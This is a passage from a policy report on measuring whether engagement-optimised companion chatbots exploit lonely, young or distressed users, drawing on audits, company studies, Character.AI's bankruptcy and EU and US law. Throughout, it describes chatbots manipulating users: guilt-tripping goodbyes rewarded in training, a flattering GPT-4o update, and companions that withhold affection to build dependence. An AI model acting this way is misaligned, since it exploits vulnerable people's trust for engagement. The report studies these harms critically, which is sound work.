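Each kind of record helps with a different part of the four-part test for exploitation (gain, vulnerability, worse outcome and cause):

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and retention by user group | How much the company gained, and from whom | Whether the design caused the gain |
| Training objectives and reward signals | Which behaviour the developers rewarded | Whether it affected real users |
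| A/B test results | Whether a design caused the gain, and that another version existed | Whether users ended up worse off |
| Full conversations | Whether the chatbot used something a vulnerable user had disclosed | What happened after the user logged off |
| Internal risk flags | Whom the company considered at risk, and since when | Whether it was right |

Investigators with access to the reward model could run a paired audit of the training signal. They would have the model score two replies to a goodbye, one plain and one a guilt trip, for a user who has mentioned being lonely and for one who has mentioned a busy social life. Suppose the guilt trip scores 0.05 higher than the plain reply for the sociable user and 0.17 higher for the lonely one. Training on those scores would teach the chatbot to put more pressure on lonely people, whatever its developers intended. The test is inexpensive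 and exposes no users to harm.

Risk flags are the best evidence of what a company knew. If a company flagged a user as being in crisis and kept sending notifications inviting them back, it can't claim it didn't know the user was at risk. This gives companies a reason not to check whether users are at risk. According to New York Times reporting in Khaleej Times, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before a project that began in autumn 2024.

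### Re-analysing old A/B tests

Companies have run A/B tests for years, so the experiment that outsiders most want may already exist. The companies usually looked for average gains, but an investigator could reanalyse the tests to find out whether those gains came disproportionately from at-risk users.

The investigator would need a complete list of tests, including those of versions the company rejected, because the company could otherwise share only a few reassuring ones. They would then identify at-risk users from information that predates each test, such as age, answers at sign-up or earlier messages. They would calculate the differential effect with minutes of use or payments as the outcome instead of harm.

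Suppose the imaginary companion app tested its two versions, and the engagement-optimised one raised daily use from 60 minutes to 90 among at-risk users and from 30 to 40 among others. The company's dashboard would show a 35% rise in average use, from 31.5 minutes to 42.5. Across all million users, the gain would divide as follows:

| | Users | Extra minutes each | Extra minutes a day | Share of the gain |
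|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk users | 50,000 | 30 | 1.5 million | 14% |
| Other users | 950,000 | 10 | 9.5 million | 86% |

At-risk users make up 5% of all users but account for 14% of the gain in minutes. They also used the neutral version more than other people did, accounting for 9.5% of its minutes, so they would have accounted for 9.5% of the gain if the design had raised everyone's use by the same percentage. Their actual share is higher than both figures, which means their use rose more per person than other people's, both in minutes and as a percentage.

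An ordinary A/B test is large enough to detect the 20-minute differential effect. With 10,000 people on each version and a standard deviation of 60 minutes in daily use, the margin of error would be about 8 minutes either way. If the investigator relied on the app's imperfect classifier, the apparent effect would shrink to about 9 minutes, with a margin of about 6.

Comparing rejected versions with released ones can also show whether choosing designs by average engagement has steered the product towards at-risk users. It has if the released versions had much larger differential effects than the rejected ones. This could happen without anyone at the company looking at that group separately.

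The re-analysis can't establish harm, because most tests are too short and don't measure wellbeing. Meta's test lasted seven days. A company that keeps a small group of users on an old version for months could compare their sleep or school attendance with other users', if both groups agreed to answer questions. Counting risk flags would be unreliable, because users may send a warmer chatbot more emotional messages, and so trigger more flags, even if they feel no worse.

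### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier uses a language model to look for one emotional cue, such as ChatGPT using a pet name or a user becoming distressed when ChatGPT is unavailable. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The researchers compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among that mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

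Heavy users' conversations contained more of every cue, but most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users whom Phang and colleagues examined closely rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. For a few people, some cues appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the cues became more common for a small minority and were steady or declining for the rest. The researchers could not tell whether the rises came from ChatGPT or from events in people's lives. They selected people by how much they used ChatGPT, so the study can't show how ChatGPT affects people who were already vulnerable.

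The classifiers also make mistakes. Phang and colleagues checked them against a small set of internal examples and applied them only to conversations in English. In the accompanying four-week trial, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones, so people who have long chats will look more emotional than they are. The researchers ran a separate analysis to allow for this. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is reassuring about the classifiers, but that comparison involved only about 400 users.

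The researchers published the classifiers' instructions, so anyone can reuse the classifiers, but only OpenAI can run them on the same conversations. OpenAI's own staff did that part of the analysis.

OpenAI's review of its own mistake, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, is useful evidence about the reward signal, the favourable A/B test and the warnings from expert testers. The review involved no classifier, so there is no error rate to check. It also doesn't break down the A/B result by type of user, so readers can't tell whether vulnerable people produced the gain. Only OpenAI could find out, by re-analysing the test.

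Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the severity in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis.

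Disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed more vulnerable. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but the same model rated vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same transcript, so a distressing conversation could raise both ratings. The study also did not compare Claude with another design.

The paper also reports on a separate set of chats that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained its chatbot to earn thumbs-up could therefore encourage the behaviour that worried the researchers. However, people who rate chats may differ from other users, and a thumbs-up does not by itself bring the company more of users' time or money.

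Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model rated the most serious cases. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Two of the four researchers work outside Anthropic, and the team published its instructions to the classifiers, but outsiders can't rerun the study without access to the conversations.

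### How many people is 0.15%?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company wrote definitions that separate healthy use from attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, consulted outside experts on them, and estimated how often signs of such attachment appeared in real conversations. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and 0.15% of that is 1.8 million people. However, the estimate dates from October 2025, and the model has changed since.

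OpenAI warns that finding a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false alarms, but it gives no error rate for this estimate. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging ChatGPT's replies, not when judging whether users were attached.

If 0.15% is the share of users that a detector flagged, the true share is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

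Suppose the detector catches 80% of attached users. The same 1.8 million flags could then mean very different things:

| False positive rate | Flagged by mistake | Flagged correctly | True number of attached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 1,680,000 | 2.1 million |
| 0.10% | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 750,000 |
| 0.14% | 1,680,000 | 120,000 | 150,000 |

A detector that cleared 99.9% of ordinary users would still be wrong about two-thirds of the people it flagged. If it wrongly flagged 0.15% of ordinary users, every flag could be a mistake. The imaginary app's classifier, which wrongly flags 5% of ordinary users, would flag about 60 million people here.

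OpenAI could estimate the number of false alarms by having clinicians review a sample of flagged users who consented. Missed cases are harder to count. In the table's first row, a reviewer would have to check about 2,900 unflagged users to find one missed case.

Even an accurate count would measure attachment, not harm, and would cover only a single week. The number of people affected over a year could be much higher if different people show signs of attachment each week.

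The same publication contains better evidence about whether a workable alternative existed. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80% in real use. On a deliberately difficult test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had already credited GPT-5 with meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy reliance in *Helping people when they need it most*, but outsiders could not tell how much room for improvement remained.

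Safer designs need not be less popular, either. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which are internal notes on signs of self-harm or violence, and users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. If engagement was also unchanged, a company would have little basis for arguing that such a protection would drive users away.

### How outsiders can get the records

Gambling researchers have obtained account records largely through agreements with operators. In the Australian evaluation of problem-gambling models, researchers could link customers' survey answers to their betting accounts. A chatbot company could similarly let researchers link users' survey answers to their account records. But under voluntary agreements, companies choose what to share and can stop cooperating after an unwelcome result. Chai Research and Meta published A/B tests showing that they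 had raised engagement, but that doesn't mean they would publish tests showing which users were harmed.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks that include harm to minors and to mental wellbeing. To qualify, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and be designated by the European Commission. A standalone chatbot is not clearly a platform or a search engine. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025, but treating it as a search engine might not give researchers access to conversations that involve no search. Data on a chatbot inside Instagram may be easier to get, because Instagram is a designated platform. Companion apps can be far too small to qualify. Character.AI, for example, had about 12 million monthly users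 worldwide in October 2026.

Courts can compel companies to hand over emails, test results and training documents, which makes lawsuits the best route to evidence of what staff knew. According to OpenAI, a court has brought a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT together in a single California proceeding. This should make it easier to request the same documents for all of them. But judges often keep such documents confidential, and settlements can end a case before a trial makes them public. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued Character.AI in 2024, and the case ended in a settlement in October 2026, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). Lawsuits also concentrate on the worst cases, so they provide little evidence about how common harm is.

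Regulators can demand records covering all users. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Companies can't decline, but the public may wait years for the results. The FTC took almost four years to publish its report after issuing similar orders to social media and video companies in 2020.

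Users can also donate their own chats. This requires no cooperation from the company and respects each donor's choice, but donors differ from other users. Their chats also don't show the reward signal or which version of an A/B test the donors received.

Outside researchers could answer most questions without a copy of the conversations. They could write the analysis in advance, have the company run it on its own servers, and receive only the totals for each group. An independent auditor would have to check that the company had used the right data and not left out awkward tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their instructions for classifying conversations, so other companies could start with those.

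### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that its chief executive cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' concern about lawsuits. Average use was about two hours a day, according to court filings. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. That is a loss of about 70 cents per monthly user, so heavy use did not make the app profitable.

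Character.AI put its platform up for auction together with its users' chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the records covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. Researchers would want this combination of data to study exploitation, but a buyer could use it to pick out people who had discussed suicide or loneliness and aim products at them. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening bidder's contract placed no limits on how the bidder could use the data.

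Many users probably expected their chats to be private. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a court filing in which a chatbot calls itself "a safe, confidential space". Character.AI's privacy policy said the company did not sell personal information for money, but the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Forty-two attorneys general asked the judge to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. The judge accepted the opening bidder, a newly created company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, only on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors.

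Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, but not the app or the chats, for $20 million. Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

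The company now says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. Adults' chat histories will transfer so that those users can keep using the app. But a 15-year-old who claimed to be 18 may count as an adult, and so may someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18. The attorneys general wanted to exclude chats that people wrote as minors, which would protect the user who has since turned 18 but not necessarily the one who gave a false age.

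Deleting the chats may not remove everything the company gained from them. Character.AI says it trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones notes that a model can retain personal information after the company deletes the original chats. In earlier cases, the FTC made WW International and the photo app Everalbum destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Character.AI has told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where its training data came from and what consents applied, so the court could use those records to check whether the same remedy is appropriate.

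Deleting the records would protect the teenagers but destroy some of the best evidence of how the app affected them, including evidence from before and after it ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. The court could instead have an independent custodian keep the records sealed, run approved analyses on them and then delete the records. Bidders have already received information about the app's safety failures. The attorneys general say Character.AI has not shared that information with the court, the states or its users.

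## Deciding when harm is significant

In the imaginary companion app, the engagement-optimised version harms 8 more of every 100 at-risk users than the neutral version does. A regulator who knew this for certain would still have to decide whether that justified banning the design. Laws on AI and consumer protection use words like "significant", "serious" and "substantial" without giving a number. Gambling researchers and regulators have attached numbers to harm, and each number has drawn objections.

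### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or another person. The fullest official reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. In the Commission's reading, every element must be present and a plausible causal link must connect them:

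| Element | What an investigator has to show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The users affected belong to a group the article covers | Age, disability and finances recorded at enrolment |
| Objective or effect | The provider or the system aims to change behaviour, or the system changes it anyway | Training rewards, internal documents, A/B tests |
| Material distortion | The change in behaviour is substantial | Extra time or spending compared with a neutral version |
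| Significant harm | Serious harm has happened or is reasonably likely | Trials, natural experiments, health and school records |
| Causal link | The exploitation changed the behaviour, and the behaviour led to the harm | Trials that measure both use and harm |

Age covers children under 18 and older people. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so lasting depression might qualify, but a month of low mood would not. Social and economic situations include extreme poverty, and the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count.

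According to the Commission, loneliness does not count as a "specific social situation" because anyone can experience it. This excludes a lonely 40-year-old, although a lonely 14-year-old is still covered because of her age. The reasoning is open to challenge, since anyone can also lose a job, and a court might decide that an adult with no friends or family does qualify.

The exclusion affects how harm should be measured. Suppose that 20,000 of the app's 50,000 at-risk users are adults whose only vulnerability is loneliness. If the design affects them as it affects the others, they account for 1,600 of the 4,000 extra cases of harm, and those 1,600 would not count under Article 5(1)(b). A trial with 325 at-risk users in each group would include only about 195 per group whom the article covers. For these users, the margin of error on the 8-point effect would be 7.2 points, barely small enough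 to exclude zero. Investigators preparing a case should therefore recruit participants by legal category.

Lonely adults may have some protection under Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the target is. But an investigator must show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, which Article 5(1)(b) does not require. A chatbot that begs users not to leave might meet that test, though one that is merely warm probably would not.

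### Intent, distortion and rewards for children

Neither ban requires proof of intent. The Commission also accepts that a system can have an implicit objective that nobody programmed. This could apply to a chatbot that learned during training to target users who reward harmful replies.

A company's knowledge may still matter. The Commission explains that a system does not automatically exploit people in poverty if biased training data causes it to disadvantage them. A provider does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but fails to correct it. If regulators applied the same reasoning to other groups, an app that treated everyone alike but harmed children more might escape the ban until its developers learned of the greater harm.

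"Material" distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour, but the Commission sets no minimum size for that effect. The engagement-optimised version of the app raises at-risk users' daily use from 60 minutes to 90, which looks substantial. Staying an extra 80 seconds after one goodbye does not look substantial, though a daily delay at bedtime might.

The Commission's example closest to loot boxes is a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and give personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. A loot box with the same odds for every player would not fit, because it does not adapt to the child. An AI companion that learned when to show affection and when to withhold it would be closer to the example. An investigator would have to show that the timing of the affection changes with the child's behaviour.

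The Commission lists severe consequences of such reward schedules, including anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm. It supports this with a meta-analysis of the association between adolescents' social media use and depressive symptoms. The meta-analysis is weak evidence about reward schedules because it covers social media use in general and cannot show whether the use or the symptoms came first. A regulator can use the Commission's example to recognise the kind of design to look for, but would still need evidence that a particular design does harm.

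### Harm that builds up

The Commission suggests judging significance by the severity of the harm, its cumulative effects, how many people it reaches and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Short-lived effects count for less unless they happen often. An hour of lost sleep, for example, is minor if it happens once but not if it happens four nights a week for a school year.

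The Commission notes that psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent. The harm need not have happened yet, as long as it is reasonably likely. A four-week trial that finds no average effect is therefore weak evidence for the defence if the alleged harm takes a year to develop. The trial does not help the regulator either, who still needs some reason to expect the harm, such as worsening sleep or repeated failures to cut down.

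The guidelines describe two companion apps with much the same design. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues that make users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour, so it may fall under the ban. The second uses human-like features that make users more engaged but are unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence, so it is lawful. A description of the product is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so the decision depends on evidence about users.

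Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects regulators to judge addictive designs case by case. But the Commission sets a lower threshold for children, since a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for them, and it recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain.

A provider is not responsible for harm from outside causes that it could not reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression after an unrelated event. Whether the provider tried to prevent foreseeable harm also matters. The same 8-point effect would look worse if the provider had tested a safer version and decided not to release it.

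Lawmakers can also ban an AI practice without setting a threshold for harm. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. To enforce the ban, a regulator has to show what the system made and that the person did not consent, which is far easier than measuring a user's dependence.

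### Europe's proposed tests

The EU's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would require providers of chatbots that minors can use to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A regulator would no longer need to show significant harm, but would need a defensible measure of dependence. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, doubts that anyone can say where attachment ends and dependence begins, and notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A chatbot that tells a child it missed her may do no harm in any single conversation, yet make her more reliant on it over several months.

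The proposal would also stop these chatbots from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Regulators could check this rule with a paired audit, by telling the chatbot something and asking about it the next day. A rule about a feature is much easier to enforce than a rule about dependence, but this one would also block harmless uses of memory, such as remembering how far a child had got in her algebra.

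The proposed Digital Fairness Act, published in November 2026, would come closer to covering lonely adults. Its definition of vulnerability includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Bereavement could qualify, and perhaps severe isolation, but ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough. Continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026), so an investigator could present extra time on an app as a distorted decision without having to find a purchase. The proposal would also ban loot boxes for minors and require an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

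Both proposals use the term "addictive design", which had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU law or proposal, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Neither proposal is law yet. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that consumer law already prohibits designs that use data and behavioural weaknesses to keep people online, and that the AI Act only complements it. Consumer law has no significant-harm threshold, so this route would require less evidence of harm than Article 5.

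The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental well-being. The Act does not clearly define well-being (Verfassungsblog, 2026), but a regulator can act against poor risk management without counting how many people were harmed. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law (European Commission reply to the European Parliament, 2026).

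### Substantial injury in the United States

The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, *substantial injury* that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Companies can use the avoidability condition to argue that users can delete the app.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The European Commission, however, expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. If each case was mild, the imaginary app's 9,500 extra cases among users who are not at risk might therefore count in the United States but not under Article 5. Emotional harm is harder to use in the United States because, under the policy statement, it does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. An investigator would do better to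 document lost money, missed work or risks to health.

State chatbot laws mostly require specific safeguards, so finding a breach doesn't require measuring harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft also restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision. People injured by a violation can sue the operator.

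Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026 and criticises many proposals for their "nebulous" definitions of harm. He also opposes mandatory time limits. A proposed federal law, the CHATBOT Act, would instead let parents set limits and switch off rewards and notifications. Companies can't test a product against a vague definition of harm. But a precise rule can also miss harmful use. For example, a reminder every three hours wouldn't help a teenager who opens an app for ten minutes every hour of the night.

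Companion companies had settled five wrongful-death cases by August 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. A settlement does not establish that the chatbot caused the death. In a trial, the family would usually have to show that it was more likely than not a cause, which statistics alone may not do. Of the app's 10,000 at-risk users who come to harm under the engagement-optimised version, 6,000 would have been expected to come to harm under the neutral version too:

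$$\text{share of harmed users explained by the design} = \frac{20 - 12}{20} = 40\%$$

If the design protects nobody from harm, the chance that it caused any one user's harm is 40%, before considering anything else about that user. A court could therefore reject each of 10,000 claims for lack of proof even though the design had harmed 4,000 people, whereas a regulator does not need to know which 4,000 were harmed. Conversations showing how the chatbot treated a particular person could raise or lower the 40% figure for that case.

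### How gambling turned harm into numbers

The best-known cut-off in gambling research is a score of 8 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). The index's developers compared it with older clinical measures and interviews. The cut-off has held up better than the bands below it. Other researchers later proposed starting the moderate-risk band at 5 instead of 3, because the existing bands did not separate people well.

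A fixed cut-off lets researchers compare studies, but surveys using the same cut-off can produce very different estimates. Britain's Gambling Commission estimated from a survey completed online or on paper that 2.5% of adults scored 8 or more in 2023. The Health Survey for England had put the figure at about 0.3% in 2021. The surveys differed in how they recruited people and asked the questions, and an eightfold increase in two years is hard to believe. If a law took effect when, say, 1% of users scored above a cut-off, whether it applied would depend heavily on how the survey was run.

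*Lower-risk gambling limits* are based on behaviour instead of symptoms. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction advises people to gamble no more than 1% of household income before tax, gamble on no more than four days a month, and avoid regularly playing more than two types of game. To set these limits, researchers used data on more than 60,000 people in eight countries to plot how the share reporting harm rose with spending and frequency, and looked for levels above which the risk clearly increased.

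These limits are easy to understand and give people something to act on before they are in trouble. However, the curves show an association that may not be causal, since people whose lives are already going badly may gamble more. The risk also rises gradually, so choosing an exact limit means judging how much risk is acceptable. Someone in debt may be unable to afford even 1% of their income, and may read the limit as permission to spend that much.

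A limit on chatbot use based on such curves could deprive lonely people of company without preventing any harm. Researchers would first need to test daily caps in a trial. Even then, the same limit would be hard to justify for a student practising French and a teenager confiding in a companion chatbot at 2 a.m.

Britain also uses spending to decide whom a gambling company must check. In February 2025 the Gambling Commission lowered the trigger for a basic financial check to net deposits of £150 in 30 days. For this check, the company searches public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy orders and court judgments over debt. The government had also proposed more detailed assessments for customers who lose £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days, with lower limits for people under 25. The Commission tested these assessments using data from credit agencies.

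Under the basic check, £150 is a reason to look more closely, not proof of harm. This is the check's main advantage, because £150 is trivial for some customers and a week's food for others. Bettors and the racing industry object that financial checks are intrusive and may push people towards illegal websites. The basic check can also miss someone who spreads losses across several companies or has borrowed from relatives, because public debt records show neither.

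A chatbot company could use a similar two-stage system. If a user frequently sent messages between 1 and 5 a.m. and repeatedly tried to override a daily cap, the app could offer a break and a few questions about sleep and daily life, without assuming that the user was in trouble. But this system would not address a design that harms people who never trigger it.

### High risk in one group, most cases in the other

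The app's number needed to harm (NNH), the number of users for each extra case of harm, is 12.5 for at-risk users and 100 for others. Even so, 9,500 of the 13,500 extra cases occur among the others, because there are far more of them.

A lawyer arguing exploitation would emphasise the NNH of 12.5 because it shows how much more dangerous the design is for vulnerable people. A public health official might emphasise the total of 13,500. Neither figure is misleading. The NNH supports protecting at-risk users, while the total supports changing the design for everyone, provided the other users' harms are severe enough to outweigh what they would lose from the change.

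Banning the whole app would be a mistake if the earlier assumption is right and 22% of at-risk users would come to harm with no chatbot. A ban would lead to 1,000 more cases in this group than leaving the engagement-optimised version in place, whereas switching these users to the neutral version would prevent 4,000. Whether the harm is significant is therefore a separate question from whether to ban the product.

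### A trial against a threshold

Suppose a regulator decides that an effect of more than 5 percentage points on at-risk users is significant. A trial with 325 at-risk users in each group finds the expected 20% and 12%. The difference and its 95% margin of error are

$$8 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{325} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{325}} \times 100 = 8 \pm 5.6 \text{ points}$$

The plausible range runs from 2.4 to 13.6 points. All of it is above zero, so the trial is good evidence that the design does some harm. But the harm could still be below the 4-point threshold, so this statistically significant result does not establish "significant harm" in the legal sense.

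To have an 80% chance of showing that the effect exceeds 5 points, the trial has to detect the 3 points between the threshold and the true effect:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2656}{(0.08 - 0.05)^2} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ in each group}$$

That is seven times as many people, although the design is no less harmful. With 2,300 in each group, the same result would be 8 ± 2.1 points (5.9 to 10.1). Finding those 4,600 at-risk participants through the app's classifier would take about 10,000 interviews.

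The law may not require that much certainty. With no other information about the design, the smaller trial would imply about an 85% chance that the true effect exceeds 5 points. That is well above "more likely than not", and a regulator could fairly call it "reasonably likely". Requiring the whole 95% range to lie above the threshold is a scientific convention that does not appear in Article 5.

Who has to provide the proof also matters. If the two versions were equally safe, and 12% of at-risk users came to harm under each, the company could expect to rule out a 5-point effect with about 660 people in each group. It is therefore easier to show that a harmless design is safe than to prove significant harm from one with an 8-point effect. This is an argument for making large companies test their designs before release, since they also have the users and the records.

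### Benefits, deaths and what a trial can't rule out

A threshold of 5 points needs to be justified. Switching at-risk users to the neutral version would spare 8 in every hundred from harm but deprive 2 of a benefit. If losing a benefit were as bad as being harmed, any reduction in harm above 2 points would justify the switch. A 5-point threshold makes sense only if each lost benefit counts two and a half times as much as each harm, or if switching has other drawbacks. Stating these weights lets critics dispute them.

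Deaths are harder to include. With the invented disability weights used earlier, the design's common harms add up to 147.5 lost years of healthy life over three months. A 15-year-old who dies loses about 65 years, so three such deaths would outweigh all 13,500 other cases.

An ordinary trial is too small to rule out three deaths among the app's 50,000 at-risk users, so a trial with no deaths provides almost no reassurance. When researchers follow *n* people and none of them dies, the highest death rate still compatible with the result is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. If nobody died among the 325 at-risk users on the engagement-optimised version, the rate could still be nearly 1%, or about 460 deaths among all 50,000. Ruling out even three deaths would require following all 50,000 on that version and seeing none die.

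Investigators can examine each death alongside the person's chatbot conversations and medical history, check whether the chatbot discouraged them from seeking help, and test whether it still gives similar replies. Such a review can identify dangerous behaviour that the company should fix immediately, but it cannot show how many deaths the chatbot causes or prevents.

Many people would object to adding deaths and mild harms into a single total. If a mild harm has a weight of 0.02 and lasts three months, 13,000 such harms equal one death at age 15, but they would say no number of mild harms equals a death. Others would reply that refusing to compare the two lets a rare death decide the outcome, even if that means losing a product that comforts many people. A regulator can show this disagreement by publishing the total for common harms separately from the findings on deaths.

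### How much proof is enough

A regulator can make two mistakes: restricting a design that was harmless, or allowing one that was not. The better choice is to act when the probability of harm, *p*, satisfies

$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a wrong restriction}}{\text{cost of a wrong restriction} + \text{cost of a missed harm}}$$

If the regulator wrongly imposed the neutral version, 1,000 at-risk users of the app would lose a benefit every three months. If the design does have its 8-point effect, leaving it alone would allow 4,000 extra cases of harm but preserve those 1,000 benefits, a net loss of 3,000 if one harm counts the same as one benefit. The regulator should then act if the probability that the design has this effect is above 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 3,000), or 25%.

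How much evidence of harm is needed depends on the remedy. Weak evidence is enough to require AI companions to give a plain goodbye, because this places almost no burden on users. Barring every teenager from companions needs much stronger evidence, because some would lose real support and others would move to apps with fewer safeguards. The Commission's advice to be cautious with children fits this reasoning if the protective measure is reversible and imposes little burden, but it is less convincing if the measure could itself harm children.

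Waiting for a larger trial also puts users at risk. If the trial took nine months and harm continued at the same rate, another 12,000 at-risk users would be harmed before the results were available. A regulator can impose a temporary measure in the meantime and remove it if the trial shows little effect.

### A decision table

The regulator should publish its threshold and how it will respond to the results before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, if the result is 8 ± 5.6 points, a company will argue that only effects above 5 count, and a campaigner will argue that any effect above zero does. The published plan should specify the app version, the groups, the main outcome, the follow-up period and what happens if a third of participants drop out.

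It should also set out how to combine different kinds of evidence. Audits and company records can show that a design gains from vulnerability, but they should not raise the estimate of harm, because neither measures what happens to users offline. If a trial and an observational study disagree about effects within three months, the trial should usually prevail. For harm that takes a year to appear, a good natural experiment may be the better evidence. With a threshold of 5 points, the plan might look like this:

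| Evidence of harm to at-risk users | Do audits or company records show a gain from vulnerability? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial range entirely above 5 points | Yes | Prohibit the design for the affected groups |
| Trial range above zero but including 5 points | Yes | Make the neutral version the default for these groups while a larger trial runs |
| Trial range above zero and extending past 5 points | No | Treat the design as an unsafe product, not as exploitation |
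| Trial range including both zero and 5 points | Yes or no | Require cheap, reversible changes and enlarge the trial |
| Trial range entirely below 5 points | Yes or no | Do not ban; publish the result and keep checking for slower harm |
| No trial, but a sound natural experiment or study of new users finds harm | Yes or no | Protect minors by default and test the protection in a trial |
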